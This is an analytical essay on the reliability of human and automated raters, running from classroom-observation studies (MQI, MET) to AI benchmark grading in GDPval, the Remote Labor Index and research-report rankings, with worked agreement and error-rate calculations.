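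The sources of variance also differ greatly between items. Raters can easily see whether a class solved one problem in two ways, and half of the variance on that item lies between lessons. It is much harder to see whether a class developed a general rule from examples, and nearly 70% of the variance on that item is residual. The raters' expertise and training were the same for both items, so the wording of a rubric can matter as much as the choice of rater.

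More raters cannot make up for having seen only one lesson. For the teacher's explanations, an unlimited number of raters watching the same lesson would raise the coefficient for teachers to at most 11.7/(11.7 + 21.3), or 0.35. Reaching a dependability of 0.65 would take about 14 lessons, each watched by a different rater.

School essays take less effort to rate reliably. Song and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.81 for human raters, with eight ratings per student. Eight ratings per teacher, from two raters who both watch the same four lessons, would give 0.52 for explanations. Part of the gap probably comes from the people being rated rather than the length of the material, because language learners differ more in their writing than certified teachers do in any one teaching habit.

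### Models that agree with people better than people do

Two families of AI models scored the same lessons from transcripts. Rose Wang and Dorottya Demszky had prompted ChatGPT in 2023, in three ways and without training it on the ratings, to score the four main items. Hardy trained five encoders, small models that turn text into scores, on the human ratings. ChatGPT received the cleanest passages, with teacher and student labeled, while the encoders received plain text without speaker labels.

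To measure agreement, Hardy correlated each rater's scores with those of a randomly chosen human rater of the same lesson.

| Rubric item | Agreement with a human rater: humans / encoders / ChatGPT | Generalizability for teachers: humans / encoders / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 / 0.46 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Imprecise language | 0.28 / 0.41 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.15 / 0.08 |
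| Response to students' errors | 0.32 / 0.46 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 / 0.39 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.09 / 0.00 |

The encoders agreed with a human rater better than another human did on all 13 items. They also had higher Cohen's kappa on nine items and higher exact agreement on seven. By the usual standards of machine learning, this performance is "superhuman".

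The encoders' advantage over a second human rater is less impressive than it sounds. Noise in both raters' scores lowers the correlation between two humans. A model's scores can be less noisy than a the second rater's, because training on thousands of ratings from many people averages out most of the individual raters' noise. For explanations, two humans correlate at 0.27, so by the attenuation formula a model that reproduced the average of a very large panel would correlate with one rater at √0.27, or 0.52. A much worse model, whose scores correlated at only 0.6 with the panel's average, would still reach 0.31 and beat the humans. The encoders' 0.46 is good, but a model can beat 0.27 without detecting anything in the lesson that people miss.

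The right-hand column of the table shows that the encoders' scores for teachers' explanations had a generalizability of zero, meaning they showed no detectable stable difference between teachers. The scores for students' explanations had the same problem, though the encoders again had higher agreement than the human raters (0.47 against 0.39). Without speaker labels, an encoder can hardly tell a teacher's explanation from a student's. Hardy concludes that the encoders had found ways of talking that tend to occur in highly rated lessons but are not specific to how well the teacher explains things.

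This is a plausible reading, but the zeros are not conclusive. The test set held about a tenth of the transcripts, or at most about 160, so most teachers had only one or two lessons in it unless the lessons came from a small number of teachers. A study of that size can easily estimate a small teacher component as zero. The encoders also scored zero for major mathematical errors, where speaker labels should matter less, and they had a higher coefficient than the human raters on eight of the 13 items. Across all items, the coefficients were almost equal, at 0.106 for the encoders and 0.114 for the human raters.

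ChatGPT did badly on both measures, with an overall coefficient of 0.007. Its scores barely changed from one rubric item to another. These results come from 2023 models prompted without examples, and are weak evidence of how current models would perform on the same transcripts.

### Correcting the correlations for noise

A low correlation between a model and a person can mean that they respond to different things, or only that both are noisy. Hardy tries to tell these apart with the attenuation formula, in an unusual form. The human score and the model score come from two different lessons by the same teacher:

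corrected correlation = correlation across lessons / √(human coefficient × model coefficient)

Using different lessons matters because the formula assumes the errors are unrelated. If the person and the model scored the same lesson, anything odd about it would affect both scores and make them look more alike. A verbal habit that happens to fill one lesson should not carry over to the next, unless it is the teacher's own.

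With coefficients this low, the observed correlations are tiny even when a human and an encoder measure exactly the same quality. For imprecise language, the denominator is √(0.09 × 0.15), or 0.12, so in that case their scores would correlate at only 0.12 across lessons. The correction also magnifies sampling error, so a chance shift of 0.03 in the observed correlation shifts the corrected one by about 0.26.

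After correction, the encoders agreed with people on most items. Hardy judges the encoders at least as valid as human raters on two of the four main items, imprecise language and the response to students' errors. The correction can't be applied to teachers' explanations because the formula would divide by zero. ChatGPT's correlations stayed low after correction, which suggests that noise was not the reason for its poor agreement.

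Human raters had a corrected correlation of 1.0 with each other on every item, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. When both raters are human, the correlation across lessons and the coefficient that divides it both estimate roughly the teacher's share of the variance. Their ratio should therefore be near 1 whatever the raters are responding to, including a bias they all share. Hardy adds that a value of 1.0 does not necessarily mean perfect correlation and can indicate that the errors are not random.

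### A model of each rater

A G-study gives one number for how much raters differ in leniency. It does not say which raters are harsh, and it treats a three-step scale as if it were a ruler. The hierarchical rater model, which Richard Patz and colleagues introduced in 2002, estimates each rater's habits separately. It has three levels:

- Each teacher has an underlying ability, which follows a normal distribution across teachers.
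- The ability and the difficulty of the rubric item determine the probability that a lesson deserves a 1, a 2 or a 3. This deserved score is the lesson's true score, ξ.
- Each rater sees the true score imperfectly and reports some score k.

On the third level, the probability of reporting k is proportional to

exp(−(k − (ξ + φ))² / 2ψ²)

Here φ is the rater's bias, negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one, and ψ is the rater's inconsistency. If a lesson deserves a 2, a rater with no bias and a ψ of 0.5 gives it a 2 about 79% of the time, and a 1 or a 3 about 11% of the time each. A rater with the same ψ but a bias of −0.5 gives it a 1 as often as a 2 and almost never a 3. A rater with no bias and a ψ of 1 still gives it a 2 most often, but only 45% of the time. The last two raters both disagree often with their colleagues, but only the harsh one's scores could be corrected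 by adding a constant.

Without the middle level, a model may make the common mistake of counting ten people's scores for one lesson as ten separate pieces of evidence about the teacher, which makes its estimate of the teacher's ability look far too certain. In the hierarchical model, the ten scores give a precise estimate of the score that lesson deserved, but the teacher's ability remains uncertain because only one lesson was rated.

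Hardy fitted one statistical model to the human and AI ratings, so their biases are on the same scale. ChatGPT was lenient, with an average standardized bias of 0.85. Hardy then estimated each rater's bias separately for Black and White teachers whose lessons deserved the same score. ChatGPT was harsher towards Black teachers by an average of 0.62, possibly because it handled African-American English less well. The encoders did at least as well as people on the four main items, but all the encoders were biased against Black teachers on the item for developing generalizations. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that item were top scores, so the encoders had very few examples of good lessons to learn from.

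One of the trained human raters was also much harsher towards Black teachers, especially on an item about whether the presentation was clear. The MQI training materials include the instruction to ask what the teacher "was trying to say", which leaves a lot to the rater's interpretation. On that item, the interaction between teacher and rater made up 13.4% of the variance, compared with less than 5% on ten of the 13 items. With one rater, the coefficient for clarity could not exceed 9.0/(9.0 + 13.4), or 0.40, however many lessons that rater watched.

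The method can detect a rater who differs from the others, but not a bias that all the raters share. Any model trained on their labels learns that bias too.

### Adding a model to a human rater

Hardy uses a D-study to estimate whether a model would improve a school's existing ratings. In this design, a person watches 15 minutes of each lesson and a model reads the whole transcript. The calculation divides the total teacher variance from both kinds of rater by that total plus their combined error variance.

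Suppose one human rating has a teacher variance of 0.12 and an error variance of 0.88, so its dependability is 0.12. Adding scores from a model with no teacher variance and an error variance of 0.30 would lower the dependability to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.88 + 0.30), or 0.09. Adding a rater helps only if its scores contain enough signal to outweigh their noise. In the D-study, ChatGPT's scores did not, and adding them made the human ratings less reliable.

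The encoders helped on some items. In Hardy's example, one administrator who visits two lessons, combined with three encoders, improves dependability as much as two administrators who each visit five, with 80% fewer visits. No school has tried this, and Hardy advises against using the encoders for real evaluations, even under human supervision.

Another weakness is that the calculation counts any stable difference between teachers as signal, whichever rater it comes from. A model that always gave higher scores to teachers who talk fast would add a lot of stable variance and so raise the estimated dependability. The D-study is therefore safe to use only for items on which the model has passed the corrected-correlation test.

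### A second observer or a second lesson

The NCTE raters worked for researchers, whereas *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel* (Ho and Kane, 2013) studied people who evaluate teachers as part of their job. In Hillsborough County, Florida, 53 school administrators and 76 peer observers (experienced teachers on leave from the classroom) scored videos of 67 teachers. Each observer gave 24 scores, for a total of more than 3,000, or about 46 per teacher. The rubric had four levels and covered ten competencies, such as managing behaviour and asking questions.

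The study was part of the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a large research programme that the Gates Foundation funded. The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) reports a reliability of 0.51 when a teacher's own administrator watched one full lesson. Reliability rose to 0.58 if the same administrator watched a second lesson, and to 0.67 if a different administrator from the school watched the second lesson instead. Adding a second observer therefore raised reliability by more than twice as much, for the same observation time.

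The three figures are enough to work out why. With the total variance of one score set to 1, the teacher accounts for 0.51 and error for 0.49. The rise to 0.58 implies that about 0.24 of the error changes from lesson to lesson, while 0.25 stays the same across lessons scored by the same observer. Adding a second lesson with the same observer halves only the error that changes between lessons. Adding a new lesson with a new observer halves both parts, so the predicted reliability is 0.675, close to the reported 0.67. On these figures, an administrator who watched every lesson a teacher gave all year would reach a reliability of about 0.67, no better than two administrators who each watched one. Rounding in the published numbers could move that limit by about 0.02 either way.

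One reason may be that observers make up their minds early. Ho and Kane found that a good or bad impression from the first few videos of a teacher tended to linger. Later scores then partly repeat the earlier ones.

The NCTE ratings show a somewhat different pattern. On most items, raters had almost no lasting preference for particular teachers, and the lessons themselves varied more. For teachers' explanations, one rating has a dependability of 0.12. Adding either a second rater for the same lesson or a second lesson with the same rater would raise it to about 0.18, and adding a second lesson with a second rater would raise it to 0.21. The NCTE raters scored narrow items in short segments, which leaves less room for an overall impression than a rubric filled in by a teacher's boss. But in both studies, the best use of another hour is to have a new rater score a new lesson.

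In the Florida study, scores based on the first 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60% as reliable as scores based on the whole lesson, and took a third of the time. If a full observation has a reliability of 0.51, a short one has about 0.31. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three short observations, each by a different person, would have a reliability of 0.57. The MET project found that one full observation by the teacher's administrator plus three short ones, each by a different peer, would reach 0.67. It still recommended at least one or two full observations, because some competencies often did not appear in the first 15 minutes.

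Administrators scored their own teachers 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than peers did, but ranked them in much the same order. This leniency would therefore affect which teachers reached a pass mark, but not how they ranked. Administrators' scores also differed more between teachers than peers' scores did, which raises reliability. The MET project counts this as an advantage, but the larger differences could also come from what administrators already believed about their staff. Two administrators in the same school may share those beliefs because they have heard the same things. The similar rankings from outsiders suggest that prior beliefs did not have a large effect.

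### How far the coefficients vary

Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero (2026), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings*, collected the results of 15 generalizability studies, nearly all from the United States. The median reliability of one observation by one rater was 0.38, and three quarters of the estimates were below 0.50. Their figure for the Florida study is 0.39, lower than 0.51 because it is not limited to the teacher's own administrator. Their figure for MQI in the main MET study, which had more than a thousand teachers, is 0.14, close to Hardy's 0.114. But a study of 20 kindergarten teachers found 0.81 for one MQI score. The rubric alone does not determine the reliability, and estimates from small studies can vary widely.

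Their own data come from a teacher-training charity in Argentina, where raters had one hour of instruction. Each trainee taught two lessons, and one person rated each lesson. When the same fellow trainee rated both lessons, the coefficient was 0.75 in both years. When a different trainee rated each lesson, it was 0 in the first year and 0.51 in the second.

The lower coefficients are probably more accurate, though they are rough because each group had only 20 to 43 teachers. When each peer rater observed only one teacher, a generous rater raised both of that teacher's scores and nobody else's, so the analysis could only count her generosity as a difference between teachers. This is Brennan's "problem of one", and it means the higher coefficients don't show that one rater per teacher is the better arrangement. The charity used the scores to decide which trainees needed help, so with one rater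 per trainee, some of that help would have gone to people who had been assigned a harsh colleague.

### From lessons to AI outputs

The design advice applies directly to AI systems if we treat them as the teachers and their outputs as the lessons. A developer comparing two systems should spread raters over many outputs rather than have a large panel read a few. Hardy's check on the encoders also applies to automated judges. A judge that agrees with people about single reports may still rely on cues unrelated to the quality it is supposed to score, and comparing its scores with human scores of other reports by the same system can reveal this.

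AI evaluations have an advantage over studies of recorded lessons. No two teachers gave the same lesson, so the variance between lessons reflects both how hard the topic was and how well the teacher taught that day. Developers can give every system the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't affect the comparison.

The sizes of the variance components do not carry over to AI outputs, because they depend on the three-point scale and on how much these teachers differed. AI systems may differ by much more or much less. The raters could not skim the videos, and everything they needed was on the screen. Someone judging a research report can skip pages and may have to look up its sources, which probably adds disagreement that the lesson studies could not measure. Scoring in segments of seven and a half minutes also suits a lesson better than a report, whose parts depend more on one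 another.

Judgments of lessons can also be checked against students' later exam results, a test of validity that reports usually lack. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) describes the NCTE collection as one of only two educational datasets that record teaching practice, classroom material and student learning on a large scale. The MET project went further by randomly assigning classes to teachers. Teachers who had scored well the year before on a combination of observations, student surveys and test gains went on to produce larger gains. The equivalent for research reports would be a record of which ones led readers to better decisions.

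## Professional deliverables compared by practitioners

Hardy could estimate variance components for recorded lessons because he had the raters' individual scores. Two prominent tests of AI on professional work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, publish little more than how often their raters agreed. In 2025, raters agreed 71% of the time on GDPval and 94% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. But the two groups answered different questions, and after a correction for chance, GDPval's raters probably agreed at least as well as the Remote Labor Index's.

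### How GDPval compares deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks, which professionals in 44 occupations wrote from their own work. The human grading covers the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, five per occupation. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a deliverable such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. The paper reports that the average task takes an expert about seven hours, though one of its tables gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5.

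In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the raters work in the occupation that the task comes from. They see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. They rank the deliverables, classing the AI's work as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's. A comparison takes over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when a rater sees the task for the first time. Each of seven AI models attempted every task three times, and three raters judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

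The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so some raters may have known which deliverable came from an AI.

This design could separate more sources of variance than most. The three attempts would show how much a system's result depends on luck, which single-attempt evaluations can't measure, and the three raters would show how much it depends on who judges. With the individual verdicts, an analyst could also estimate how much of the variance comes from systems, tasks and the interaction between them, and perhaps how lenient each rater generally is towards AI work.

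Two confounds would remain. Every system is compared with the same human deliverable, so if the professional did unusually poor work, all seven models look better, which is another instance of Brennan's "problem of one". And because no rater judges the same pair twice, a rater's stable preferences can't be separated from the random variation between one reading and the next.

Patwardhan and colleagues published none of these components. They report win rates by model, sector, occupation, file type and task length, and agreement rates overall and by model. They leave out Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because the verdicts are ordered scores, although alpha also works for ordered scores.

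### From agreement to a label error rate

Each rater either prefers the AI's deliverable, prefers the professional's, or calls a tie. Agreement between two raters is scored 1 if their verdicts match, 0.5 if only one calls a tie, and 0 if they prefer opposite deliverables. Average agreement was 70.8% between human raters and 65.7% between human raters and an automated judge built on GPT-5. Both figures exclude 12 tasks that the automated judge could not grade reliably.

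To turn agreement into an error rate, suppose for the moment that there are no ties and that every comparison has one right verdict, the one that a large panel of similar practitioners would reach. Suppose also that raters miss it independently of each other, all with the same probability p. This p is the label error rate. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.71

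The solution is p = (1 − √0.42)/2, or 0.176, so one rater is right about 82% of the time. The majority of three raters is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.92

The same assumptions put a ceiling on the score of any automated judge. A judge that always gave the right verdict would agree with a single human only 82% of the time, because the human is wrong in the other cases. If a judge is right with probability a, and its errors are unrelated to the human's, its agreement with one human is

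a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

Setting this to 0.66 gives a ≈ 0.75, so the automated judge is about 7 or 8 percentage points less accurate than a practitioner, although the gap in agreement is only 5 points.

The agreement rate also depends on how many raters produce each human label. If the labels came from the majority of three raters instead of one, the same judge would agree with them 71% of the time, and a fourth practitioner would agree 77% of the time. To compare agreement rates from two papers, a reader needs to know how the labels in each were made. The error rate also matters for training, because more than one in six verdicts from a single practitioner would be wrong.

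In generalizability theory, 71% agreement between two raters corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 (2 × 0.71 − 1) when verdicts divide evenly. Hardy's data gave the same coefficient for one expert's rating of one lesson on most of the main rubric items.

A model's overall win rate is much steadier than a verdict on one deliverable. With 1,980 independent verdicts, its standard error would be 1.1 percentage points. The nine verdicts on each task are not independent, but even if they correlated at 0.42, the standard error would be only 2.3 points, plus any error from the raters' general leniency towards AI.

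### Do the assumptions hold?

GDPval's results show that the raters' error rate varied between comparisons. If raters had erred 17.6% of the time on every pair, a model whose work was always worse than the professional's would still have won 17.6% of its comparisons by mistake. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so raters must have erred less often on its deliverables and more often on some others.

How much this matters depends on how the difficulty is spread across pairs. Suppose 42% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and practitioners are evenly split on the other 58%. Agreement is then 0.42 + 0.58/2, which is again 71%, but the consequences are very different.

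| | All pairs equally hard | 42% obvious, 58% toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 82% | 71% |
| The majority of three is right | 92% | 71% |
| Highest agreement a judge could reach with one rater | 82% | 71% |
| Four raters split two against two | 13% | 22% |

Adding raters does not help in the right-hand column, because there is no shared opinion for them to find. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives values between the two columns, so 82% and 92% are the most favourable readings of GDPval's agreement rate. Three raters per deliverable hardly help to distinguish the mixtures, because if three raters choose between two options and two of them picked at random agree 71% of the time on average, all three agree 56.5% of the time, whatever the mixture. A fourth rater on a few hundred pairs would help distinguish them, as the last row shows.

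Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to win. A low win rate by itself raises agreement, even if raters notice nothing about the work. Two people who each preferred GPT-4o's work in a random 12.5% of cases would agree 78% of the time.

Ties complicate the calculation because they can earn half credit. Suppose each rater calls a tie on a random 15% of comparisons. For overall agreement to be 71%, two raters must agree in 77% of the cases where both state a preference, which implies that each stated preference is right about 87% of the time. Yet the two raters would give identical verdicts on only 58% of pairs. The published percentage is therefore compatible with raters who are fairly accurate when they state a preference but still give different verdicts on about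 two pairs in five.

Some comparisons also probably have no single right verdict. Practitioners judged structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. If one accountant cares most about the totals and another about whether the file is ready to send to a client, they may disagree about the same spreadsheet without either being mistaken. The formula would count this rater-by-output interaction as error.

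OpenAI gave GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts, who preferred the AI's version in 23% of their ratings. This is almost the same as the figure expected from how often raters disagree. Raters disagree on 29% of comparisons, and in half of those, or 14.5% of the total, the first rater preferred the professional's version. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so a second rater would be expected to reverse at least about 24% of those losses (14.5/61). The re-judging thus confirms how often practitioners disagree, but it doesn't show which of them was right. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", which suggests that many of the losses were narrow. Only about 3% were catastrophic, meaning that the deliverable would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

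The assumption that raters make errors independently is the hardest to check. Suppose that in 10% of comparisons, all raters miss the same buried miscalculation, which makes the deliverable that seems better the worse one. Raters would still agree 71% of the time, but a single rater would pick the better deliverable 76% of the time instead of 82%, and a majority of three would do so 83% of the time instead of 92%. Raters who recognise and dislike AI writing would have a similar effect.

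### Why the Remote Labor Index found 94% agreement

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs, that had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. Three raters compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, and the recommended maximum was 20. Raters therefore spent less than a fifth as long on each judgment as GDPval's raters did, although the projects were about four times as long as GDPval's tasks.

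The raters could be quick because their instructions told them to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a critical flaw, and such flaws were common. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Accepting a project takes longer because a rater has to check all of it.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects and the worst 0.8%. With so few successes, 94.4% agreement is weak evidence of reliability, since two raters who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time. The formula that gave 82% for GDPval doesn't work when nearly all the verdicts are the same. It gives 97% here, but someone who rejected every project without reading it would do slightly better.

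The raters' agreement about successes can still be roughly estimated. They disagreed in 5.6% of pairs of verdicts. If both raters accepted 1.7% of deliverables, about the agents' average success rate, then each accepted 1.7% plus half of 5.6%, or 4.5%. When one rater accepted a deliverable, a second would have accepted it only 38% of the time. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.35.

Mazeika and colleagues guarded against this by re-checking every deliverable that raters had accepted. They also examined 50 random comparisons for wrongly rejected work, found none, and concluded with 95% confidence that raters had wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of deliverables. The best score was 2.5%, so even this error rate, which would be low for most purposes, allows a true score of about 8%.

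The raters also separately compared two AI deliverables for the same project and decided which was closer to being acceptable, with ties allowed. This took 17.4 minutes on average. They gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and opposite verdicts 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one rater had a preference and the other called it a tie. If these figures refer to pairs of raters, the agreement rate under GDPval's half-credit rule is 0.569 + 0.372/2, or 75.5%.

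| What raters decided | Average time | Identical verdicts | Agreement with half credit | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: AI's work or a professional's | over an hour | not published | 71% | about 0.4 |
| Remote Labor Index: acceptable to a client or not | 11 minutes | 94% | no ties | about 0.35 |
| Remote Labor Index: one AI's work or another's | 17 minutes | 57% | 75.5% | 0.42 to 0.49 |

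The last column is an estimate. For the two comparisons with ties, it assumes preferences divide evenly between the sides. The range in the bottom row covers tie rates from 19%, the lowest rate consistent with the published figures, to 40%.

About 19 of the 24 points that separate the Remote Labor Index's 94% agreement from GDPval's 71% disappear when the Index's raters compare AI deliverables with each other instead of accepting or rejecting them. The remaining 5 could come from differences in the raters, the tasks or the use of ties. The Index used the same kinds of project and the same rating system in both exercises, but the question and the quality of the work both changed, so it's hard to divide the 19 points between them. Raters almost always agree when they accept or reject hopeless deliverables, while two flawed deliverables may be so close in quality that raters have little basis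 for agreeing on which is better. Asking the accept-or-reject question about AI work that passes around half the time would separate these effects.

GDPval's graders spent longer reading, but their agreement was not visibly better. The hour may still have been useful, because a faulty tax calculation takes longer to notice than a faulty animation, which is visible in seconds. Two people who each spent 15 minutes on a tax file might agree very well on how professional it looked and both miss the error.

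### Scores since 2025

The systems in both papers are now several generations old. In GDPval's 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These percentages count ties as successes, so if raters called a tie on a fifth of the pairs, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60%, not 50%. Counting ties also changes the gap between models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) lists 60% wins and 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro, and 50% wins and 21% ties for GPT-5.2. The Pro version leads by 3 points if ties count as successes and by 10 if they don't.

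Brand and Burnham also point out that neither benchmark states how many people judged its later results. The 2025 agreement rate doesn't show how reliable those later judgments are. If a model wins 71% of comparisons, ties 14% and loses 15%, raters who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would score 67% on GDPval's measure of agreement. In 2025, the corresponding figure for the best model was around 50%. Agreement of 71% would now be only four points above chance, and so almost no evidence that the judgments are reliable.

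The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. At a success rate of 15.8%, raters would agree only 73% of the time by chance, so a new agreement rate would be far more informative than the old one, but the announcement doesn't include one. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables improved, and proposed using more experienced raters and longer evaluations to address this.

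Results can depend as much on the question evaluators are asked as on the model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. This doesn't contradict the high scores on GDPval, which uses different tasks. A deliverable can also beat one professional's attempt and still not be good enough to use.

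The cost of human judgment has made automated judges attractive for both benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and set its threshold so that it passed roughly 3% of deliverables from four older models, about as many as people had. On newer models it passed far more than human raters did, 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Gui's essay-scoring programs failed in the same way when applied to a new year's exam, preserving the order of the candidates but not the overall level of their scores.

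One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how this can happen. The task was to make a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the model in the right software to see this, and a person in a hurry might not do so either.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs GDPval's public tasks with AI judges in place of practitioners. Its first version, GDPval-AA, used one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and compared AI deliverables only with each other. The second version uses a rotating panel of three models, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In late November 2026, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1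 Pro with 1856. A nine-point lead means Opus 5.5 should win about 51% of its comparisons with Muse Wonder Full. The margins of error are around 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

More comparisons would shrink those margins but would not remove any preference that the three judges share. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version and took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's deliverables may have been worse, or the judges may favour the products of longer work more than a practitioner would. Only human judgments of the same deliverables could settle which explanation is right.

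## Research reports ranked by experts, and the automated judges checked against them

Before replacing human raters with an automated judge, developers usually compare its verdicts with those of experts on some of the same outputs. The comparison is hard to interpret when the experts disagree with each other. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI examined this problem for AI-written research reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Two experts comparing the same pair of reports agreed 55.0% of the time, and the automated judge agreed with an expert 51.6% of the time.

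### Three reports at a time

The reports answer questions from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 real users' questions about computer science. Its automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores and averages them:

- Answer recall is the share of the necessary points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to.
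- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, at about $31 an hour. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading reports by three of six systems and giving them gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Each ranking of three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged each pair, which must have taken more than 300 hours and cost about $10,000.

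In a smaller exercise with 45 questions, the experts judged the four qualities separately before ranking the reports. Each question took 90 minutes and had only one expert.

### How ties change the agreement rate

The 55.0% agreement rate includes only identical verdicts. If one expert calls a tie and the other slightly prefers the first report, they count as disagreeing, just as they would if they preferred opposite reports. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if a tie against a preference earns half credit.

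Half credit for ties cannot raise agreement from 55% to 82.9%. Even if every disagreement involved a tie, it would add only half of the remaining 45%, for a total of 77.5%. The 82.9% would make sense if only opposite preferences counted as disagreement, with full credit when just one expert called a tie. In that case, the experts preferred opposite reports in 17.1% of pairs, and just one of them called a tie in another 27.9%. Half credit would then give 69%, close to the 71% on GDPval.

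Ties have a similar effect in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where annotators compared AI-generated research ideas. The annotators gave identical verdicts in 44.0% of cases but contradicted each other in only 10%.

| What raters compared | Identical verdicts | One tie, one preference | Opposite preferences | Agreement with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports (ScholarQA-CS2) | 55.0% | 27.9% | 17.1% | 69% |
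| Research ideas | 44.0% | 46.0% | 10.0% | 67% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 56.9% | 37.2% | 5.9% | 75.5% |

The first row assumes that 82.9% is the full-credit figure. Under the strict rule, the experts who ranked reports agreed about as often as the Remote Labor Index's raters, but they preferred opposite outputs almost three times as often.

The strict rule also counts experts as disagreeing when one calls a tie on close reports, by giving two golds, and the other picks a winner, even if both see the same difference in quality. If both experts called a tie on 3% to 10% of the ScholarQA-CS2 pairs, they named the same winner in 72% to 75% of the pairs where both had a preference, well above the 50% expected by chance.

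### The automated judge and single reports

The judge's continuous scores are almost never equal, so Hwang and colleagues counted small differences as ties and set the threshold so that the judge called ties as often as people did. The judge's agreement with an expert was 51.6%, 3.4 points below the experts' agreement with each other. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the two levels of agreement are similar.

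This is true of the average, but on the pairs where both experts gave the same verdict, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time. Some of those shared verdicts will be coincidences, so a third expert would not have matched all of them either. Without a third expert, we can't tell whether a person would have done better.

The choice of systems has a larger effect. Hwang and colleagues recalculated both agreement rates for smaller groups of systems:

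| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The automated judge does worse than a second expert when the systems are close in quality and better when they are far apart. So a developer could report that the judge is worse or better than an expert, depending on which systems they compare.

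A judge could produce the last row's figures without reading the reports. Suppose a judge always prefers the best system to the worst, and each expert does so 83.7% of the time, regardless of the question. The judge would then match an expert 83.7% of the time, and two experts would agree 73% of the time (0.837² + 0.163²). Both figures fit the published ones. In the first row, where knowing the system helps little, the judge's agreement with experts is only slightly above the roughly 37% that random verdicts would reach if about 17% of them were ties. Each of these two rows covers only about 40 pairs, so the exact values are uncertain. But much of the judge's agreement with experts seems to come from differences between systems, and little from differences between reports of similar quality.

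### Why the ranking of systems can still be sound

Hwang and colleagues measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For single reports, tau between the judge and the experts was 0.25, or 0.36 where the experts agreed. For the overall ranking of the six systems, the corresponding values were 0.40 and 0.60.

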